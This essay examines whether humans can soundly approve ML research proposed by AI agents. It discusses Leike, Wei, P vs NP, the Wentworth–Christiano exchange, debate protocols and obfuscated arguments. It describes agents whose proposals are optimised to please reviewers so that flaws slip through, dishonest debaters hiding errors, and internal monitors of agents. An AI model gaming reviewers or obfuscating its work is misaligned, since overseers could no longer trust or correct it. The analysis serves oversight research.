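# Is checking AI-proposed machine-learning research easier than producing it?

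## The claim that checking is easier, and how it supports human sign-off

Machine-learning research is the work of finding better ways to build and train AI models. People did nearly all of it until a few years ago, but AI systems now do a growing share. An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and can write code and operate a computer over many steps. It can suggest a change, run the experiment that tests it and write up the result. The change and the evidence for it are the proposal. A person then decides whether the change goes ahead, and that decision is the sign-off.

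While the agents are weaker researchers than their human reviewers, sign-off is ordinary supervision. Once the agents are better, reviewers have to judge work they could not have done themselves. One argument that they can still do this is that checking work is easier than producing it.

### What a reviewer can examine

Suppose an agent at an AI company proposes a change to a language model's training recipe, meaning the settings, data and procedures used to make the model. The change slightly increases the reward for short answers during post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model behaves. The agent reports that the new recipe gains two points on a coding benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and causes no loss elsewhere. A researcher has an afternoon to approve or refuse the change.

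The idea itself takes the least effort to check. The researcher can ask whether anybody has tried it before and whether there is a plausible reason for it to work. Neither answer is strong evidence of whether the idea will work, since sensible ideas often fail in machine learning and odd ones sometimes succeed.

She can also check the code by reading the changed lines, running the automatic tests and comparing the program with its description. She can look for changes that the description omits, such as a new default setting in another file. She can learn what the program does from these checks, but much less about how it will affect a model with billions of adjustable numbers.

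The training run leaves logs, which record the settings, the data files and the model's error over time. Matching them against the code takes minutes. But an agent may have launched twenty runs and reported the best one, and that run's logs don't show the other nineteen. Repeating the run is a stronger check, but it takes as much computing as the original. One repeat may not be enough, because results vary with the seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a run.

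At the evaluation stage she can rescore the model's answers, search the training data for leaked benchmark problems, and ask whether the agent tuned the old recipe as carefully as the new one before comparing them. She can also score both models on a held-out test that the agent never had access to. Once both models exist, this takes little work and largely settles whether the two-point difference is real.

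The last thing to check is the written claim. Its first half, "two points up", concerns one number, but its second half, "no loss elsewhere", concerns everything else the model does, including behaviour for which nobody has written a test. The researcher can confirm that the agent reported its test results correctly, but can't devise the missing tests in an afternoon. The agent did almost no work to produce the second half, since it only ran the company's standard tests and wrote a sentence. Ease of checking can justify the sign-off only if this half is easy to check too.

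### Leike's argument

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives five reasons for hope, one of which is that "Evaluation is easier than generation", meaning that checking work is easier than producing it. At the time, Leike led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He argued that if this principle holds, people can leave most of the producing to AI systems and spend their own time on checking, which would speed up research even if the systems were slightly worse researchers than people.

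He also applied the principle to a training method called recursive reward modelling. People use AI assistants to judge an AI system's output, those judgements train the system, and the improved system then helps people judge harder tasks. Each round works only if assisted people keep an advantage over what Leike called "similarly smart AI generators".

He supports the principle with everyday cases, formal puzzles and the peer review of scientific papers. A sport worth watching must let the audience see who is winning, but it must also be hard enough to play well that the best players stand out. A viewer of the strategy game StarCraft can tell who is ahead from each player's units and economy, and a football crowd can look at the scoreboard. Comparing smartphones is far easier than building a better one, whether the comparison is of memory or of fuzzier qualities like how a phone feels in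 the hand. He also argues that no firm could put as much effort into judging an employee's work as the employee puts into doing it. If judgements made with less effort carried no information, promotions and firings would be random, and firms that skipped appraisal should be beating those that do it.

These cases are good evidence that people can often rank finished work with little effort, but weaker evidence that they can find hidden defects. A football score follows from the rules, so nothing the crowd misses can change who won. Phone buyers and employers have months of experience to judge from. The employment argument shows that appraisal is somewhat informative, and Leike did not claim it was perfect, but a reviewer who must stop a rare and damaging proposal needs a more reliable way to judge.

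Nutritional supplements, Leike's own exception among consumer products, look more like the training recipe than the phone does. They often lack the benefits or ingredients that their makers advertise, and some contain unhealthy contaminants. Without laboratory equipment, a buyer can judge them only by how she feels after taking them, and low-quality products flood the market. Similarly, someone approving a change to post-training cannot see what it contains by using the model for an afternoon, and the change's bad effects may take time to surface.

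He gave other counterexamples. Writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a given signature is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. He warned that work built to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. He also left open how much of the advantage remains when the evaluator isn't allowed to run the work. If she suspects that code contains a trap, she has to review it before running it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the trap.

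Leike thought his examples were strong evidence that the principle holds for alignment research, but not proof. He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This is a fair account of how much depends on the principle, but it gives no further reason to believe the principle is true, since that situation might be the real one.

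### From similar systems to better ones

Leike's proposal for delegation was fairly narrow. He wanted a "minimal viable product", an automated alignment researcher good enough to speed up the people working on the problem. It would exceed human level in a few domains at most and could be worse than people in the rest. It would need no internet connection, no long-term memory, no permission to run arbitrary code and little ability to set its own goals. He noted that AI systems were not yet smarter than people, "so we're not facing the real problems yet". An agent that runs its own training experiments falls outside at least one of Leike's limits, because it has to execute code.

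Even if checking work takes less skill than producing it, it doesn't follow that people can check, and so soundly approve, proposals from systems that are much better researchers than they are. If the system is about as skilled as the reviewer, the principle implies that she can check its work. If the system is far more skilled, checking its work may still take more skill than she has. Suppose the reviewer's skill is 100. She can check work that takes 105 to produce and 90 to check, but not work that takes 200 to produce and 150 to check, even though checking the second is still much easier than producing it. Skill is not really a single number, but the conclusion still wouldn't follow if we split it into several.

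So extending the claim to superhuman proposals requires an extra premise, that checking stays easy as producing gets harder. This holds for some questions. When two chess programs far stronger than any human play each other, a beginner who knows the rules can see which one gave checkmate. But she can't tell which side stood better at move twenty, and a grandmaster may not be able to either; Leike conceded that evaluating a chess position can be hard. In the recipe case, checking the two points on the coding benchmark is like recognizing checkmate, while checking "no loss elsewhere" is closer to judging the position at move twenty.

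Leike proposed raising *h* with AI assistance. He cited an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50 per cent more flaws than they did unaided. The model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people, so the result is encouraging about assistance in general but is little evidence about tasks that are too hard for the reviewer.

Leike also described a case where assistance would fail, taken from other researchers' work on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. An AI system that predicts biological processes extremely well but cannot explain its predictions designs a drug. Even with equally capable assistants, people cannot tell whether the drug is safe without trials, and the trials would miss very slow side effects. Leike's answer was that people should distrust the model's work and "discard it if we can't rigorously evaluate it". People following this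 rule would also discard good drugs and good training recipes that they could not evaluate.

He thought that loss acceptable for an AI system that does alignment research, because it does not compete with other systems in a market. A company improving its main product is under more pressure to accept proposals, because a rival may take the gain from any it refuses. The rule also works only if reviewers recognise the proposals they cannot evaluate, since a reviewer who wrongly believes she understands a change will not apply it.

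### Wei's conditions for an easy check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) discussed the same idea in relation to training. He used the term "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes much longer to fill in than to check, and any layperson can quickly see whether a site like Instagram works, though a team of engineers may need years to build it.

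Wei gave equal space to tasks where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking someone else's data-processing program takes about as long as writing it. For some tasks, checking takes longer. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Wei wrote that many scientific hypotheses also take longer to test than to propose.

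His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He broke verifiability into five conditions, and the recipe proposal meets some of them better than others.

| Wei's condition | What it requires | The recipe proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Holds for the coding score, fails for "a better model" |
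| Fast to verify | A few seconds per solution | Fails if someone has to repeat a training run |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions checked at once | Depends on how many spare computers the company has |
| Low noise | The check tracks real quality closely | Scores shift with the seed, and a benchmark is a stand-in for usefulness |
| Continuous reward | One can rank many solutions to one problem | Holds for the score |

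Wei's evidence for the law is that AI systems have so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. He also remarked that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because popular benchmarks would then include few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI systems could have failed.

If the law is roughly right, systems should become superhuman first on tasks that are easy to check, where a weaker reviewer can keep up. That is some reassurance about human sign-off, but it is limited because a system that learned to write excellent code on easily checked exercises can use that skill on a proposal whose effects nobody can verify quickly.

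Wei's most practical point is that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases spares the reviewer from reading the code. The equivalent for the training recipe is a large set of held-out tests written before any proposal arrives. Someone still has to do this work, only earlier, and the tests cover only what their writers thought of.

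### Three meanings of "easier"

People who call checking easier may mean that it takes less time, takes less skill, or goes wrong less often. These can differ within a single case. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to write a program that removes low-quality documents from a model's training data, and a competent engineer takes three hours to read it. Checking takes longer than producing here, but it takes less skill, because she can follow each filtering rule even if she could not have devised the set herself. Her verdict may still be wrong even if she reads every line correctly. The rules might happen to remove most documents in which people admit to mistakes, and she would learn this only by examining the documents the program removed from a collection of billions.

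Leike's comparisons assumed a slow human producer, such as a team designing a phone, but AI can now produce some work faster than people can check it. The software researcher Martin Monperrus points out that an AI system generates a full scientific paper in minutes, while each submission takes a reviewer hours. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that automated papers need automated verification. Similarly, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, as Claude produces more code. Reviewers therefore have less time for each item, and hurried reviewers miss more, though this doesn't mean that reviewing a program now takes more skill than writing it.

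The three meanings of "easier" matter to sign-off in different ways. If checking takes less skill, a person could judge a system more capable than she is. The time a check takes determines whether she carries it out or approves without checking. Whether her approval protects anyone depends on errors, particularly the miss rate, which is the share of flawed proposals that a check lets through. Leike's examples of sports, phones and jobs are mostly evidence about time and skill.

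### Where experts demand human approval

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024). Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", they wrote that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". This includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the clause covers a training recipe for a company's next model if an AI system devised it.

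The clause requires people to approve and assist, but it doesn't require the approver to find out anything first. The assistance requirement guarantees that a person takes part, but someone who starts the training run and approves it without understanding the change has still met the clause's literal requirements.

Later texts are stricter in some respects. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a meeting in Venice, asks developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. This puts a burden of proof on developers, which an approval requirement alone does not. For self-improvement, however, developers have to prove only that no system improves itself without approval. An authority could therefore confirm that a person signs every proposal without learning whether that person checked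 it properly.

An expert text published by the World Economic Forum (2025) lists "unauthorized self-replication" as a red line, a phrase that leaves open who authorises it and on what grounds. Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, a blog summary of similar proposals, includes a ban on significant self-improvement without "explicit human authorization", though that wording may be the blog's own. These clauses seem to presuppose that whoever approves a change can tell a good one from a bad one.

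### How much research AI systems now do

Most figures on AI's role in AI research come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) presented an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026), meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It at least "collaborates" on more than 90 per cent and works fully autonomously on none. Anthropic drew the ratings from its internal records, including Slack messages (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 2026). It concedes that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks (Business Today, *Anthropic says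 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026). OpenAI's comparable statement is vaguer, saying only that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). The nearest thing to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data and interviewed staff over about eleven weeks. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for much of the gain (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important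 parts of model training. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's September figures also suggest how thinly human attention is spread. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor examines every action before it takes effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour by agents and don't judge whether research results are sound. The researchers who supervise Claude also do their own checking. The count of blocked actions doesn't show how often the monitor missed something it should have stopped. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes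 that companies track whether their ability to oversee AI research keeps pace with its acceleration, because existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not capture this.

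## What theory says about checking and producing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike added a mathematical example to his everyday ones. He noted that most computer scientists believe two classes of problem, P and NP, are different. If they are, checking is formally easier than producing for a large class of problems. That is correct, but it helps humans sign off on research proposals only if those proposals belong to that class.

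### P and NP

Finding out whether some of the numbers 12, 19, 27, 35, 44, 58, 63 and 81 add up to exactly 153 may require trying as many as 255 selections. Confirming that 19, 27, 44 and 63 add up to 153 takes only three additions. Each extra number in the list roughly doubles the possible selections, so a list of 60 has more than a billion billion of them, while checking one selection still takes at most 59 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but nobody has found one that stays fast on every long list of numbers with many digits.

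P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In the puzzle, the selection is the proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem. Most computer scientists think that NP also contains problems outside P, including this puzzle, but nobody has proved it.

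The definition of NP requires short, checkable proofs only for "yes" answers. If no selection adds up to 153, the person who tried all 255 has no short proof of that. Nobody knows how to write one for every list where no selection reaches the target, and most computer scientists doubt that anyone can.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that people draw the wrong lesson from P and NP. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So if P and NP differ, we learn only that checking is easier than producing among those problems, and nothing about problems outside the class.

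His counterexample concerns computer programs, some of which halt (finish running) while others run forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, for instance one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because no single program can answer correctly for every program.

Rice's theorem extends this to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never outputs a password". For any such property, no general procedure can always tell correctly whether an arbitrary program has it.

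Both theorems are about methods that must answer correctly for every program. A person can often settle the question for a single program. For example, a program with no loops or recursion halts. She can also refuse a program when she can't tell, which those methods may not do.

A commenter under Wentworth's post offered an example that doesn't involve an impossible problem. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but there is no known quick way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the two primes, checking becomes easy.

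### The exchange with Christiano

Paul Christiano co-invented AI debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He replied that Wentworth had shown something fairly mundane, that making a thing that clearly has a property can be easier than deciding whether a borderline thing has it. For example, making a pile of sand more than six inches tall is easy, because one can pile up twelve inches. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and a precise definition of "tall". But a customer who receives that pile can ask for a taller one, just as someone who asks for a program that halts can send back one whose halting depends on a deep mathematical question.

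This reply answers the halting example, because a reviewer doesn't have to judge every conceivable submission correctly and can insist on work that includes a proof. As a result, she will send back some sound work because its proof was missing or too hard to follow.

Wentworth answered that the main problem was flawed work that looks sound, not borderline cases. A claim about software usually has to hold for every possible input, and someone who wants flawed work approved can search for flaws that the checker will miss. He also suspected that people's intuition that checking is easier comes from a biased sample, since they mostly outsource tasks whose results they can judge. Both points are correct. Christiano's rule of asking again whenever something looks unclear filters out work that confuses the reviewer, but not flawed work that convinces her.

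Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how good a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he said, almost nobody would think themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. Fraudsters face a meaningful chance of being caught, and he thought delegating to AI systems requires no more than that.

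Christiano is right about most delegated work. An employer who catches half of all fraud can still run a business if it survives the other half and the people caught lose more than they gained. That catch rate is not enough when a single miss does irreversible damage. His argument therefore holds for ordinary research but not for the rare proposal that could do serious harm.

He then applied the principle a second time. He thought checking is hard almost entirely because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to watch all of them. But once somebody claims a particular place has a security hole, confirming the claim is usually easy, so AI systems can search for flaws and people can confirm what they find. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

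This is the strongest argument in the exchange. Wentworth didn't give an example, though he suggested a programming contest where he would look for one. The argument also fits the experiment Leike cited, in which a model's critiques helped people find more flaws. It applies only partly to training recipes. A reviewer can test in minutes a critic's claim that the new model has become worse at arithmetic in French, but confirming a claim that the change will make some later model less honest could take a whole training run.

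Wentworth then argued that the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, because people wouldn't notice one if they saw it. He pointed to jury trials, which are notoriously unreliable, as a sign that an ordinary person often can't follow one lawyer's correct rebuttal of another. A commenter replied that juries may be unreliable for other reasons.

Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, which people can measure. They can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only an expert can confirm, and ask whether anybody can construct a hard case. In some fields, the truth also becomes clear eventually. If Alice claims that a program has a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can still prove it by exploiting the vulnerability. Christiano had looked at some entries from a contest for deceptive code and found that laypeople could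 recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out.

His answer works for software, where anyone can run the attack. It works much less well in fields where the truth comes out years later or never, and Wentworth's worry is still unanswered there.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth had fixed in advance what counts as a proof, whereas P and NP are classes of problems and a checker may choose the form of evidence. If she can choose freely, checking is never harder than producing, because she can ignore the producer's submission and run the producer's own method. The commenter conceded that this is trivial, and it gives a human reviewer little help when the method is an AI system she has no independent reason to trust. But in practice, how easy a proposal is to check does depend partly on what evidence the reviewer requires with it, as with the two primes.

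### Existence claims and universal claims

A commenter also asked what confirming individual flaws achieves, since an AI system could keep pointing out problems and people could keep fixing them without ever establishing that the work does what they wanted.

Proving that a proposal has no flaw is harder than proving that it has one, because a single example proves that a flaw exists, but examples can prove that none exists only if the reviewer can go through every case. In the number puzzle, a selection that adds up to 153 is a short proof that such a selection exists, but there is no short proof that no selection adds up to 153.

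A reviewer can reject a proposal by establishing one serious flaw, but to approve it she must establish that there are no serious flaws, even in cases she hasn't looked at. Although Christiano's argument about confirming flaws shows that a well-founded rejection takes little work once somebody has found the flaw, it doesn't show the same for approval.

An error in a proof can be easy to confirm but hard to find. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. One map on which his method failed would have refuted the proof, and it is easy to check that the method fails on a given map, but nobody found such a map in that time.

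People establish universal claims in several ways. They can check every case if there are only a few, and in mathematics they can write a proof that covers infinitely many. In most empirical work they sample, which works well for common flaws and badly for rare ones. Suppose a reviewer draws 300 of the new model's answers at random and finds nothing wrong. If at least one answer in a hundred were bad, she would have had at most about a 5 per cent chance of finding no bad ones, so she can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But she has learned almost nothing about a fault that appears once in a million answers, and a widely used model may give a million answers in an hour.

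An AI critic can search for flaws more cleverly than random sampling does. But when it reports none, the reviewer still has to judge a universal claim, that the work contains no flaw of the relevant kind. The critic's report supports that claim only to the extent that the critic is able to find such flaws. Researchers have studied mathematically when a critic's failure to report flaws is good evidence, mainly through the theory of debate.

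### Debate with unlimited debaters

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI system gives an answer, a second attacks it, and a person decides which system won. They hoped the attacker would narrow the dispute to a point small enough for the person to settle.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that submits a large software change. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. A defender traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The critic picks one step, a call to a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library behaves differently. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version isn't the one documented. The judge now only has to look up a version number,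 without needing to understand the whole change.

According to a theorem in the 2018 debate proposal, a judge with modest computing power can reach the right answer on every problem in PSPACE if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

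PSPACE also contains the universal half of the number puzzle, which is to show that no selection adds up to 153. Debate can handle universal claims like this one because when one debater makes the claim, a perfect opponent will name a counterexample if one exists. If the opponent names none, the claim is true.

The judge's share of the work can also be very small. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a computation with about a million elementary steps. One writes down the value at every step, and the other points to one step where the value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes 20 bits, plus one bit each for the claimed value and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. A computation of a billion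 steps would need only 33.

Checking takes less work only because the second debater searched a million steps and pointed to the right one. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so this search always succeeds. Real AI systems have limited computing power and may miss the step.

### Obfuscated arguments

A critic can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the error. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after testing debate with human debaters and judges, and called such arguments "obfuscated".

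Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater claims that the number has factors, and he can support this because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none. She picks a value X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one half of this must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and a widely used form of encryption relies on this difficulty for its security.

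So the honest debater picks a half at random. The dishonest debater splits that half into smaller ranges and again claims that none of them contains a factor. However many times they repeat this, nearly every range contains no factor, and a judge who looks at a few of them will find every claim correct. Both debaters know the argument is false, but neither can show which claim is wrong.

The dishonest debater can in turn accuse the honest one of hiding an error somewhere in his proof that the fast test works. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error. Barnes and Christiano found only one difference between the arguments, which is that the honest one is correct at every step and the dishonest one at almost every step.

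Leike replied to this example that people can learn how the fast tests work and accept them as evidence, so a reviewer with an AI assistant could supervise the task. He thought the harder case was an AI system with a reliable intuition that it can't support, like the system in the previous section that designs a drug it can't explain. If such a system writes code that depends on a number being prime and offers no evidence, the assistant can point out the gap. His rule of discarding what people can't evaluate then applies, whether the intuition was right or the system was trying to sneak in a bug.

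He is right about prime numbers, and Barnes and Christiano also doubted that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that errors are much easier to find in his own proof than in the factoring claim, so finding none in the proof is stronger evidence. They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments, because they thought a dishonest debater could build an argument that looked like an honest one for all of them. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they drew up had about thirty steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident at the final steps to favour the honest side.

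They concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws would break it. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument, because experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of something they could not prove step by step to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that reasoning that is short for an AI system can be too long for the system ever to write out in steps a person can judge. Both points apply to an agent that is a much better researcher than its reviewer. Its best ideas may rest on experience of thousands of experiments, and any argument it can give the reviewer may be a long reconstruction of its reasoning.

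### Debate with limited debaters

Later work looks for debate rules that still work when neither side can find the flaw in an argument. One solution, doubly-efficient debate (2024), requires the debater to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with ordinary computing power can then win, but for hard questions the full argument is usually far too long to write.

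The 2025 paper's prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the error. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim, states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. After the last round, a person judges the small claim that remains. At the start, Alice can earn a small reward, and she is more likely to get it the closer Bob's first estimate for the whole claim is to her answer. In later rounds, she gains points only by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and she gains more when the errors are larger.

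Suppose Alice makes a false claim. Bob rates it as very unlikely, so she probably misses the first reward. She then splits it into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither of them can tell which is false. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten points. If she repeats this with that subclaim, the error shrinks to about one point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate herself.

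The method has two proven guarantees. First, an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can answer her own subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Second, for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, with computing power not too far above hers, who keeps her reward low. Only the first guarantee requires stability, so the method errs towards rejecting claims, and a true claim loses if its only available argument is unstable.

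The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody can carry it out. We don't know whether training would find such an estimator. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten.

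The paper's first version was released with an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now the paper's last three authors. Once they had found it, other experts could presumably confirm it fairly easily.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. In this version, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual subclaims, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, using calculated odds, so he doesn't need to know which one is false. The debate then continues on that subclaim.

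Their main example is a claim that most of the published papers on some question support a certain view. Suppose there are 90 papers and Alice says that 60 support it. If there is no such majority, at most 45 do, so she is wrong about at least 15 of her 60. Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one of the 60 at random, and a few checks will probably find one. Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support it. A single error is enough to overturn the majority, so a random check may have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be correct, a single false step breaks it, and a random check may have only a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding that step.

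Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (rho), measures this, and its value is 4, 50 and 100 in these three cases. Bob's chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ in one round and at least 1/ρ^*d* over *d* rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, his chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions of the debate give him a 95 per cent chance of catching her. With ρ = 100 and three rounds, the same confidence could take about three million repetitions.

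Honesty is the best strategy for each side here, whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. But the theory treats human judgement as a black box that returns the right answer to the small question at the end, and the honest debater must be able to answer the subclaims. There is also a proof that no rules can do substantially better on an argument with high sensitivity, as long as they use human judgement only by asking it questions. Such an argument therefore takes a lot of work to check under any protocol of this kind.

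This matters for the training recipe in the previous section. "The new model does better on most coding tasks" is like the claim about 60 papers out of 90, and a judge can test it with a modest sample. "The change introduces no dangerous behaviour anywhere" is like the argument with 100 necessary steps, but with far more cases. In debate theory, guarantees take little effort for the first claim and a great deal for the second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2025 that debaters might have to supply machine-checked proofs for subclaims that need precision and use debate for the fuzzier ones. This would help with mathematics, but nobody has a formal proof that a trained model will behave well.

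### The arithmetic of approval

A numerical example illustrates Christiano's view that a meaningful chance of catching errors is enough. Suppose AI agents submit 1,000 proposals, 200 of which are flawed. The company's check catches 80 per cent of the flawed proposals and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the sound ones. It approves 720 sound proposals and 40 flawed ones, so 5.3 per cent of the approved proposals are flawed, compared with 20 per cent if there were no check.

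Now suppose that the agents' proposals have been optimised to please reviewers. This can happen without any intention to deceive. A company that trains agents on approvals, or keeps the agents whose work reviewers approve most often, also selects for flaws that reviewers miss, an effect the UK AI Security Institute has described for alignment research. Suppose the check now catches only 40 per cent of flawed proposals and nothing else changes.

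| | Ordinary proposals | Proposals optimised to please |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals submitted | 200 | 200 |
| Flawed proposals caught | 160 | 80 |
| Flawed proposals approved | 40 | 120 |
| Sound proposals approved | 720 | 720 |
| All proposals approved | 760 | 840 |
| Share of approved proposals that are flawed | 5.3% | 14.3% |

Three times as many flawed proposals get through. To the company, the second situation may even look like an improvement, because the approval rate has risen from 76 to 84 per cent and the reviewers are finding fewer problems, just as they would if the agents had improved. The company can tell the difference only by measuring the miss rate directly, for example by submitting proposals it already knows to be flawed.

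The agents might also improve while they learn to please. Suppose the number of flawed proposals halves from 200 to 100, but the check catches only 40 per cent of them. Then 60 flawed proposals and 810 sound ones go through, so 6.9 per cent of the approved proposals are flawed, up from 5.3 per cent at the start. To get back to 5.3 per cent with the weaker check, the number of flawed proposals would have to fall to about 77.

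These figures are invented, and real ones could be much better or worse. They also don't reflect how serious each flaw is. If the 40 flawed proposals in the first case each waste a little computing time, the check is good enough and Christiano is right. But if one of them damages the model in a way that carries over to its successors, 5.3 per cent may be far too high.

### Which kind of problem a proposal is

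Complexity theory classifies exactly stated problems, and many practical questions have no exact statement. A person who wants the refrigerator that best serves her long-term values can't write down a test for it, even one that would take a computer a million years to run, so it makes no sense to ask whether her problem is in NP. "Is this a better model?" isn't a formal problem either until someone replaces it with a list of measurements, and then the check covers only those measurements.

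A single proposal can also contain several kinds of claim, as the training recipe does. Its "no loss elsewhere" is a universal claim, and whether sampling can test it depends on how common the losses would be. Theory can't predict that frequency, how often agents submit flawed proposals, whether reviewers tend to miss the flaws, or whether a critic as capable as the agent would find them. Answering these questions requires comparing what reviewers concluded about actual proposals with what turned out to be true.

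## Experiments in which a score decides: benchmark gains found by AI researchers

Checking is easiest to compare with producing when success is measured by a score. If an AI agent's job is to raise a score that a separate program computes, a reviewer can tell whether it succeeded without following its reasoning. Such tasks are called crisp because they have clear criteria for success. They provide the strongest support for the claim that checking is easier than producing, but they also show how much work people have to do before they can rely on a score.

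### Ten alignment failures

An alignment failure is model behavior that goes against the developers' intentions, such as lying under pressure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can find training methods that reduce such failures. They chose ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the truth), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). They paired each failure with a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve on it.

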